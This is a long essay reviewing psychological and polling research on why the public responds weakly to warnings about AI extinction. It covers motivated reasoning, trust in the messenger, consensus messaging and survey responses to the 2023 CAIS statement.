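People often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Anyone who has seen news footage of a plane crash can picture another one. People have no memory of an AI takeover to draw on, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films such as *The Terminator* make one easy to picture but also make it seem fictional.

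Researchers examined internet searches and found that those for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. The researchers conclude that a vivid, present-day harm engaged the public where abstract warnings had not.

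The timing is suggestive, but searches measure curiosity better than concern, and a single rise could have several causes. An actual death is also stronger evidence that AI can cause deaths than a forecast is, so even a perfectly rational public would react to it. The search data therefore cannot show that the availability heuristic was at work.

The argument about personal connection goes further beyond its evidence. It rests on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This suggests that readers might forget an abstract scenario sooner than a story about a child like their own, but it doesn't show that they would find the scenario less believable or less worrying when they read it.

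### Distance

A danger may also worry people less if it seems far in the future or likely to happen to someone else. Psychologists call this psychological distance. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 49% of Americans chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale of how risky AI would be for society. Only 35% did so for the average American and 24% for themselves.

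People generally expect misfortunes to happen to others, a tendency psychologists call optimism bias. The Italian workers believed they were less at risk from cyber threats than people of the same age and expertise, and those in information technology were the most confident. Optimism bias may help explain why so few Americans see AI as risky for themselves. But people cannot consistently expect extinction to happen only to others, because it would kill everyone. Respondents who thought AI much riskier for society than for themselves were probably thinking of smaller harms, such as job losses.

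The German survey offers a rough test of whether distance in time affects perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues measured how distant each development felt using people's estimates of whether it would happen within ten years. Across the 71 developments, these estimates had no reliable connection with perceived risk (a correlation of 0.15). For example, respondents doubted that AI would make political decisions but rated the prospect almost as risky as criminal misuse.

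This is weak evidence against distance as an explanation. The survey covered only 71 developments, so it could have missed a modest link between likelihood and perceived risk, and respondents who expected more of the developments to happen did see somewhat more risk in AI (a correlation of 0.21). Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of distance, since a person may think a catastrophe is certain but a century away.

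People seem to worry more about harms that are already happening than about future ones, according to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, an AlphaGalileo press release about a 2025 study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. But present harms are also more certain, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distance in time from the effect of certainty.

### Numbers too large to feel

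Feelings respond weakly to the number of victims, a pattern psychologists call scope insensitivity. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. People who heard that 2,000 birds would die offered about $80 on average, and those who heard that 200,000 would die offered about $88. Most people in both groups probably pictured the same thing, a single bird covered in oil.

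If the same is true of AI, a warning that eight billion people could die may feel little worse than one about a million deaths. This would help explain why extinction does not stand out from other disasters as much as its scale justifies. It could not explain why people fear an AI catastrophe less than a smaller disaster, because insensitivity to scale would make the two feel about equally bad.

People do respond to scale to some extent. In research on dread, they react more strongly to hazards that can kill many people at once. Their insensitivity to scale may therefore matter mostly when they compare two numbers that are both too large to picture.

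### Growth that is hard to picture

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant proportion. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete today takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every six months. After six months, it will be two hours. Someone who expects it to keep growing by one hour every six months will predict seven hours after three years, but six doublings bring it to 64 hours.

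Experiments since the 1970s have found this bias in many groups. Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that it affects even highly educated people who know about it. They argue that the bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, seem unrealistic to the public.

Exponential growth bias would matter most for readers who accept that AI progress is exponential but misjudge where it leads. Many sceptics, including those in Rosenberg and Karger's project, don't accept that progress is exponential. Most of the sceptics in that project were superforecasters, so they are unlikely to have had trouble understanding exponential growth.

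Public opinion only partly fits the explanation that people underestimate growth. The German public did expect less from AI within ten years than the academics did. But they thought two of the most extreme outcomes, AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of it, were more likely than the academics did. Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast, so they have noticed its speed even if they underestimate how far it will go.

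### Do people dismiss reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues' boldest claim is that extinction warnings trigger psychological defences against thoughts of death. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with such warnings. Extinction was the worst-performing theme in their message test, but the test does not show why.

The claim is based on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. The theory holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and that people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about a neutral subject, such as watching television. All then judge an essay that praises or attacks their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will defend their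 country more strongly.

Later attempts to repeat such experiments have largely failed. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants could not reproduce a classic result from 1994. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, but this made no difference. Sætrevik and Sjåstad reported a similar failure in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (2022). The effect may still exist under conditions that nobody has identified, but it is too uncertain to support a broad claim about how the public reacts to AI.

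The theory predicts that reminders of death make people cling to the views they already hold. Even if it were right, it wouldn't clearly predict that people dismiss warnings about AI. A person who distrusts technology companies, for example, might become more hostile to AI after such a reminder. If most people could not engage with the idea of extinction, it would also be surprising for so many to tell pollsters that it concerns them.

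People often avoid conversations about death, even with their families, and some may put down a report on extinction for that reason. But avoiding a subject is different from disbelieving it, and campaigners have overcome such reluctance before. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves give the example of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that made the issue a higher priority for the public. They say it succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may explain why nuclear war felt real to them, but the film also confronted them with mass death, and they should have turned away if the theory of mortality avoidance were right.

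## Motivated reasoning and party loyalty

People may also reject a warning because they would rather it were false. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

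Kunda argued that people with a directional goal search their memories for facts that support the conclusion they want, and accept it only if they can build a case that seems fair to them. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall her good marks more easily than her bad ones, without noticing that her search was one-sided. Strong evidence can still make her accept an unwelcome conclusion. If Kunda is right, wishful readers should find a forecast of misalignment much easier to dismiss than a laboratory result, because a forecast leaves more room for argument.

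Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people thought more carefully because they expected to have to justify their judgments to others. They did so only if they knew this before they saw the information. Few people who read a report on AI expect anyone to question them about it, so many may read it carelessly even if they have no wish to be misled.

### Beliefs that mark membership

Motivated reasoning has a group form, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues call identity-protective cognition. Some beliefs show which side a person is on, and someone who gives one up can lose friends, trust or even work. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who starts to express anxiety about climate change. His coworkers might shun him, and his opinion would not affect the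 climate. So he is better off agreeing with them, although everyone suffers if enough people reason this way.

Kahan and colleagues measured the values of 1,540 American adults and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. People with "hierarchical individualist" values, who respect rank and dislike interference with business, gave an average rating of 3.15. People with "egalitarian communitarian" values, who want less inequality and more collective action, averaged 7.4. The gap was slightly larger among people who knew more science and were better with numbers, though it should have been smaller if ignorance caused it. Concern rose a little with knowledge and numeracy among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell a little among the individualists (−0.12). The researchers found the same widening for nuclear power.

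The finding fits poorly with the information-deficit model, but it is easy to exaggerate. The two correlations were tiny, and the groups were far apart at every level of knowledge. Like the earlier surveys of knowledge and attitudes, this one cannot show that learning science moved anyone further from the other group's views.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

An experiment gave the theory a stricter test. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it had found. In one version, the study compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not:

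| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of the cities without one, so the cities with a ban did better. Most people instead notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the ban increased crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. They told others that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, which Democrats and Republicans have no reason to disagree about.

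Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly when the problem was about skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about guns. Politics seemed to explain the difference. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people had done the arithmetic only when they disliked the easy wrong answer.

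This suggested that a more rigorous report might divide able readers further, but the evidence was weak. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as four points.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues studied 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024). Several other teams also failed to find one. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues found no political bias in how Americans read data about the pandemic, a politically charged subject.

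Two of the original researchers replied that the failures might come from small samples that did not represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to address this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a probability panel that one of the original researchers had already agreed was representative enough. They also kept gun control as a subject and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

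Participants were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them about the same amount whether they liked the answer or not. On gun control, the subject of the original 2017 study, the results leaned in the opposite direction from that study's, with a political gap of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues count one successful independent replication of the 2017 result, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results, including Persson's.

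The claim that clever people reason in a more partisan way is therefore poorly supported. There is better support for the simpler claim that people read evidence more accurately when it favours their side, although the effect is much smaller than the 2017 experiment suggested.

### Disagreement without a motive

Even a 9-point gap need not come from party loyalty. If a study found that seat belts kill drivers, a sensible reader with no emotional stake in the matter would suspect a mistake in the study before changing her mind about seat belts. She would be relying on her prior beliefs, as Bayes' rule says she should. In 2021 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand applied this argument to the research on numeracy. Democrats and Republicans have heard different things about gun control for years, so they start with different beliefs and would judge the same table differently even if none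 of them cared which answer was true.

The objection is old. Kunda describes critics in the 1970s who explained every supposed case of motivated reasoning this way, and some theorists concluded that experiments could never settle the matter. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy article, raises a similar doubt about Kahan's results.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by accounting for what participants already believed about each policy. Prior beliefs made a difference of 6 points, and political identity still made a difference of 8. This suggests that loyalty plays some role. But surveys measure beliefs crudely, and any influence of prior beliefs that the researchers didn't measure could show up as an effect of identity.

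Yu and Opfer's own experiment, with 1,000 online workers, suggests the opposite. Numeracy widened the gap between people with different prior attitudes to gun control, but not between people with different political identities. This is weaker evidence than Stagnaro's because the sample was opt-in and the researchers preregistered the study only after collecting 429 responses. The most useful result is that drawing the same numbers as shaded lines instead of printing them in a table raised accuracy by 75%, whatever the participant's views. Many people who seemed to be defending their side may simply have had trouble comparing fractions.

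A reader who doubts a warning about AI because of what she already believes needs better evidence or a reply to her particular objection. If she doubts it to protect her place in a group, more evidence might do little to persuade her, but she might listen to a member of that group.

### Do warnings backfire?

Facts may even push people further from the truth. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. They called this the backfire effect. If this effect were common, campaigners would do better not to send reports to hostile readers.

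Corrections appear to backfire rarely, if at all. In an early draft of a study, described by the journalism institute Poynter (2016), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics, and only the one about Iraqi weapons backfired. The later version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and found no correction that reliably backfired.

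The corrections worked across the political spectrum, significantly improving beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). These percentages don't measure how much anyone's beliefs changed. The corrections also addressed specific false statements by politicians, which are easier to settle than questions about the future of AI.

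Alexander Coppock reached a similar conclusion about policy opinions in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), using a large set of survey experiments. He found that when people on opposite sides read the same information, both groups usually move towards it by similar amounts. For example, a message might raise support for a law from 60% to 64% among Democrats and from 40% to 44% among Republicans. The gap between the parties would still be 20 points, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the message had persuaded nobody.

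Battiston and colleagues also found, in their experiment on political messages about AI, that the pessimistic statement mostly shifted the views of optimists, who should have resisted it if they were defending their optimism.

### Party gaps over AI in 2026

Party loyalty can explain why warnings about AI have little effect only if the parties disagree about AI. Until recently they disagreed little, and the small difference researchers found was the reverse of today's. The 2021 paper *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that conservatives were slightly less comfortable than liberals with driverless cars and medical diagnosis by AI, and saw more risk in them. In the first study, of 400 online workers, conservatism accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort. The researchers attributed the link to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threats.

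By 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. Roser reports that in Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI. About one in ten in each party felt more excited than concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a much wider gap in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

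A fixed difference in personality can't easily explain the reversal. Voters may have taken their cue from politicians, since a Republican president has promoted AI, but the polls cannot confirm this. The 2021 questions were also about particular uses of AI, so part of the apparent reversal may come from the change of subject.

On what to do about AI, the parties look much more alike. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, calls partisan differences "negligible". Some of its results were:

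| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% |
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
| Support export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

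"Negligible" is a little strong. The survey used an opt-in panel and included about 340 Republicans. If it included a similar number of Democrats, chance could change the gap on the off switch by about seven points either way. The gap on export controls is also large enough to matter, with Republicans more supportive than Democrats.

These results are compatible with a party gap in worry, because people can want a safeguard without being very worried. A Republican who thinks AI will probably be fine may still want an off switch, just as people who don't expect a fire buy smoke alarms. Others may support controls mainly because they fear China. Republicans also favoured national-security testing of the most capable models more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%.

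Percentage gaps between the parties also shrink when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that attitudes to AI within each party follow bell curves of the same width, with Democrats slightly more worried. If 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans are concerned, then on a question where 88% of Democrats say yes, about 83% of Republicans would too. The institute found those same percentages, 88% and 83%, for the off switch. The parties may therefore differ as much over safeguards as over worry, even though the percentage gap is smaller because safeguards are so popular.

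The same calculation, applied to YouGov's wider gap, would imply that only about 71% of Republicans wanted an off-switch, which does not match the off-switch result. The phrase "very serious" may divide the parties more than a choice between concern and excitement does, or the parties may have moved apart between June and September. A single poll with different wording is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

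Support for a safeguard in a survey may not last through a political fight either. The survey did not link any of the positions in the table to a politician. People can easily agree that powerful machines should have an off switch, but they will find it harder to support a particular bill once their own party has opposed it.

Party loyalty so far explains little of why detailed warnings about AI have so little effect. If it were the main obstacle, warnings would fail with one party and succeed with the other. Yet about half of Republicans are already more concerned than excited about AI, so a Republican who admits to worrying about it is not unusual. In the paper on the gun-ban experiment, Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become badges of group identity. Americans do not split by party, for instance, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections. AI could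 still become such a badge, and campaigners could contribute to that.

### Money, enjoyment and dislike of the remedy

People have other reasons to want to believe that AI is safe. Someone who works for an AI company, or owns shares in one, would lose money if the public took the danger seriously enough to stop development. On Kunda's account, an engineer in this position might remember her employer's safety tests more easily than their limits, though she could not simply decide that the risk was zero. Income doesn't fully determine people's views, since some people who earn their living from AI warn about it.

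Enjoyment is harder to study because it could affect judgments of risk in two ways. People who like a chatbot may judge AI safe because using it feels good, which is the affect heuristic, or because they want a reason to keep using it, which is motivated reasoning. Both would produce the same survey answers. An experiment could separate them by assuring some users that they would keep the chatbot whatever anyone concluded about its dangers. This should weaken the motive to judge AI safe without changing how good the chatbot feels to use.

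A third motive is dislike of the proposed remedy, which Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. In one of their experiments, Republicans read the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures, paired with one of two policies for dealing with it. 55% accepted the forecast when the policy relied on the free market, compared with 22% when it relied on government regulation. Liberals similarly played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

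Kahan and colleagues explain the climate divide in a similar way. They suggest that individualists doubt environmental risks because they sense that accepting those risks would justify restrictions on industry. Egalitarians, who already suspect industry of causing injustice, find the same risks easy to believe.

Warnings about AI often come with a demand for a pause or a ban, which makes them vulnerable to solution aversion. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. If solution aversion applies to AI, a report that ends by calling for a ban should persuade fewer people of the danger than the same report ending with a call for standards. The survey did not test this, because it did not measure whether the proposed policy changed people's view of the risk.

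Solution aversion can also occur without motivated reasoning. A reader who sees a warning attached to a sweeping political programme may suspect that its writers chose the evidence to suit the programme. That would give her reason to trust the evidence less, even if she had no objection to the programme itself.

### Worried people can reason this way too

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning can also apply to people who have reasons to want bad news. A researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI may owe his salary, his reputation and most of his friendships to the field. Evidence that the danger is small would threaten all of them. Someone who distrusts technology companies may likewise welcome a frightening result without asking how the researchers obtained it.

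Experts can also engage in motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan cites research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they liked its conclusion. He adds that people may notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them, and that this selective noticing could itself be motivated.

Advocates are therefore poorly placed to decide that their readers are in denial, since almost any disagreement can be described that way. The gun-ban experiment suggests a fairer check, keeping the evidence the same but reversing the result. An advocate who dismisses a laboratory test in which an AI behaved well, on the grounds that the setting was artificial, can ask whether she would have dismissed the same test if the AI had misbehaved.

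## Who gives the warning and whether experts agree

People may ignore a warning about AI because they distrust the person giving it, even if they have no party loyalty at stake and no wish for reassurance. Textbooks on argument often call this a fallacy, on the grounds that an argument should be judged on its merits. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes a newer view, based on Bayes' rule, in which the source of a claim is part of the evidence for it. Most people can't check an argument about misalignment for themselves, so they have good reason to ask who is making it and why.

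### What a distrusted warning is worth

Suppose a campaigner would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. A listener who thinks the danger is 5% likely to be real (odds of 1 to 19) would move to odds of 1.125 to 19, or about 5.6%. She may be unbiased and even like the campaigner, but she thinks he would probably have given the warning even if there were no danger. A longer report would hardly help if he would have written that regardless. His silence would change her estimate more, cutting it to about 2.6%, because the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.1 / 0.2.

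*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) separates two reasons for distrust: bias and lack of expertise. In the model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert guesses, and a biased source makes whichever claim suits its side. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a speaker's warning is true, a 50% chance that he is biased and an 80% chance that he knows his subject. How far the warning should change her 5% estimate depends on what she thinks his bias would lead him to say.

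| What the listener assumes | Likelihood ratio | Her belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| If biased, he would always warn | 1.7 | 8% |
| If biased, he is as likely to warn as to reassure | 2.3 | 11% |
| If biased, he would always reassure | 9 | 32% |
| He is certainly impartial | 9 | 32% |

The last two results are the same because a speaker who is biased toward reassuring people shows that he is not speaking from bias when he warns them. His warning therefore deserves the same weight as an impartial person's, but it is still worthless if he knows nothing about AI.

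A warning also changes what the listener thinks of the speaker. If she assumes that a biased speaker would always warn, his warning raises her estimate of the danger from 5% to 8%, but her suspicion that he is biased from 50% to 88%. The warning has this effect because she already found the claim implausible. A campaigner who opens by warning of extinction may therefore lose the trust he needs for the rest of his argument.

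Young and de‐Wit tested the model in two experiments. Participants read dialogues, set in a fictional democracy, in which one character told another what a source had said about a government policy. They then estimated what the second character should believe, and the model predicted their answers well. This suggests that people understand how bias should affect trust, though it doesn't show that they apply the same reasoning when a warning concerns their own lives.

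### Company leaders who warn about their own products

The leaders of AI companies are hard to classify as sources of warnings, because they also sell the technology. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot. The question was about trust in general, though, so some people who distrust these leaders may still believe their warnings.

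People often suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing. A product that could end the world must be powerful, which may attract investors. A company leader who calls for strict rules may expect smaller competitors to struggle with them. Talk of a future catastrophe may also distract people from harm the company is causing now.

The usual reply is that a company's warnings about its own product should count for more because they go against its interest, inviting regulation and giving customers a reason to stay away. Fortune (2026) reports that constant warnings about jobs, electricity bills and the danger to children have led a growing number of Americans to reject AI, but customers may already face those problems. The reply is weaker for the warnings that matter most here, because a warning that some future system could cause extinction gives nobody an obvious reason to cancel a chatbot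 subscription.

Extinction warnings can also harm the people who give them. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the gate of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would wipe out humanity. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has complained that some of the conversation about AI is "not necessarily responsible". But such harm is evidence of a speaker's sincerity only if the speaker expected it, and few executives who spoke about extinction in 2023 can have expected harm of this kind.

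A listener who can't tell whether a warning helps or hurts the company should give it some weight, but much less than she would give an impartial expert's. More specific statements are harder to dismiss, such as a company's admission that its current product failed a safety test, which competitors can quote. A warning is also harder to dismiss when it comes from an employee who gave up valuable shares to speak freely. Focus groups that heard chief executives' warnings (described in a later section) offer some direct evidence of how people react.

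Distrust of company leaders can make their warnings less convincing, but it may also make people more worried about AI, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people who seem reckless. In the same poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

There is less evidence about other messengers. One suggestion is that warnings fail because most of the people giving them are men who work in technology, and other people don't identify with them. If so, women might resist the warnings more than men do. But an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, found that men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause in AI research. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because women may be more cautious about AI whoever is speaking. An experiment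 that gave everyone the same warning and varied only the speaker would be a better test.

### The gateway belief model

Campaigners whom the public doesn't trust can instead report what experts as a group believe. Climate researchers call this consensus messaging, and the main theory of how it works is the gateway belief model. According to this model, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate should first raise their estimate of scientific agreement. A higher estimate should make them more likely to believe in climate change and to worry about it, which should increase their support for action.

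*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) describes the original experiment. The team questioned 1,104 Americans before and after showing some of them a message about the consensus, which it put at 97% or more. The message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group, but had far less effect on worry and support for action. Multiplying the team's coefficients together implies increases of about 1.3 points in worry and half a point in support, both on scales from 0 to 100.

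Dan Kahan, the legal scholar behind the research on identity-protective cognition, reanalysed the data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). He found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original researchers replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message affected key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, through those beliefs. In *The Gateway Belief Model*, they repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans and again found the indirect effects.

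The largest international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which had 10,527 participants. Reading a message about the consensus raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and their belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10. Worry rose by 0.05, which was too small to distinguish confidently from zero. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the message would be more worried than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 51% of the time. The message had no direct effect on support for action, and adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis made no difference. The participants were unusually well educated (68% had a degree), so many of them may have already known about the consensus.

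*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) nevertheless concludes from nine studies, with 12,975 participants, that consensus messages increase support for action. Both findings could be right if the effect is tiny. A direct comparison between groups can easily miss a tiny effect, while a method that estimates each step and multiplies the results may detect it. But that method assumes each step causes the next, and researchers randomly assign only the message. People who raise their estimate of scientific agreement may simply be attentive or agreeable respondents who would have raised their other answers anyway.

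Another criticism is that people resent being told what experts think and resist the message, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Rode (2022) points out that the studies reporting this reaction left open whether it lowered support for climate policy overall. In the 27-country test, people with little trust in climate scientists still corrected their estimates of the consensus, and by more than others did, perhaps because their initial estimates were further off.

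People who hear that climate scientists agree may or may not change their minds, depending on why they think the scientists agree. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans what they would believe if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. On average, each extra point of agreement raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points. Higher agreement made the scientists in the majority seem more skilled, but also more biased, as though they might be colluding. When the hypothetical figure rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants became less convinced. In another group, reading a paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by a further 2.4 points. Explaining how experts reached their conclusion may therefore help a little, even without more detail about the conclusion itself.

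### Whether expert opinion can persuade people about AI

AI researchers have no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists. Field surveyed 111 experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The largest survey, described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%.

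The experts' 5% figure could make many people less worried. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and estimated that the public's median answer was 15%. If someone who started at 15% gave the experts' estimate the same weight as her own, she would lower hers to 10%. Someone who started at 1%, the most common answer in the poll, would raise hers to 3%. Weighed this way, the experts' figure would alarm some sceptics but reassure at least half the public, whose estimates were 15% or higher.

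The percentages people give for AI risk may not mean much. When Rethink Priorities offered words instead of percentages in its April poll, only 22% of respondents called extinction from AI within 50 years at least moderately likely. Someone who answers "15%" may just mean "probably not", and might still be alarmed by a 5% estimate from the people building the technology.

Advocates sometimes argue that even a 5% chance of extinction should frighten people, since few drivers would use a bridge if half the engineers who inspected it gave it at least a 5% chance of collapsing. Engineers can study bridges that have collapsed, but AI researchers have no comparable record for extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most respondents to such surveys analyze the risk carefully. He declined to take part in this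 one, partly because respondents had to assume for some questions that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task.

Other researchers told Scientific American that they were suspicious of the survey because of who ran it. AI Impacts, the organisation responsible, has received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as an existential threat. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that she had written about the counterarguments. Warnings that cite expert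 opinion to avoid distrust can therefore still be distrusted.

A campaigner might do better to report what experts agree should be done. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This finding doesn't include a probability of catastrophe that could reassure a worried listener. But the sample was small, and 22% did not agree. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which even a little apparent dissent among scientists weakened public support for environmental policy. An argument from expert opinion also produced a weak result in an experiment on AI catastrophe, which the next section describes.

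### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 extinction statement

The best-known appeal to expert opinion on AI is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories, who included leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the world to make preventing extinction from AI a priority "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. In the June 2023 poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

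In August 2023, Moss and Sleegers of Rethink Priorities published *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up study of written explanations from about 340 people who disagreed with the statement. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
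| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

A detailed explanation of misalignment would address some of these reasons. For example, one respondent asked why people couldn't just shut the computer off, and others assumed that AI can do only what its programmers tell it. But objections about control and capability were much less common than the view that other problems matter more, and a reader could accept every technical point and still hold that view. Very few respondents mentioned science fiction, although campaigners often worry that it makes the danger seem unreal.

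Rethink Priorities does not list distrust of the signatories among respondents' reasons. This doesn't show that distrust was unimportant, because respondents were explaining their reaction to a sentence and may not have known who had signed it. People also can't always identify the causes of their opinions.

Many respondents objected to the comparison. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", and another thought it unfair to put AI on the same scale as major world crises. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 42% of Americans had picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 8% for a pandemic and 4% for AI. The objection to comparing AI with pandemics was therefore probably based less on extinction risk than on recent experience, since COVID-19 had killed millions of people and AI had done nothing similar.

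The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI is as serious as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same category, or only that governments should pay attention to both. Someone who rejects the first reading might accept the third, and might support AI safety rules despite disagreeing with the statement. Other respondents complained that climate change was more urgent, though the statement did not mention it. That complaint may help explain why 43% of younger respondents said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of older ones.

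The study is more than three years old, and the objection that AI is not a threat yet is probably the most outdated. One respondent dismissed the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. Many seemed to think nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction, which ignores the time it might take to prepare. The objection to comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war may be less dated, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. The study did not test the statement without that comparison, so it cannot show whether removing it would have persuaded anyone.

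## Experiments that warn people of AI catastrophe

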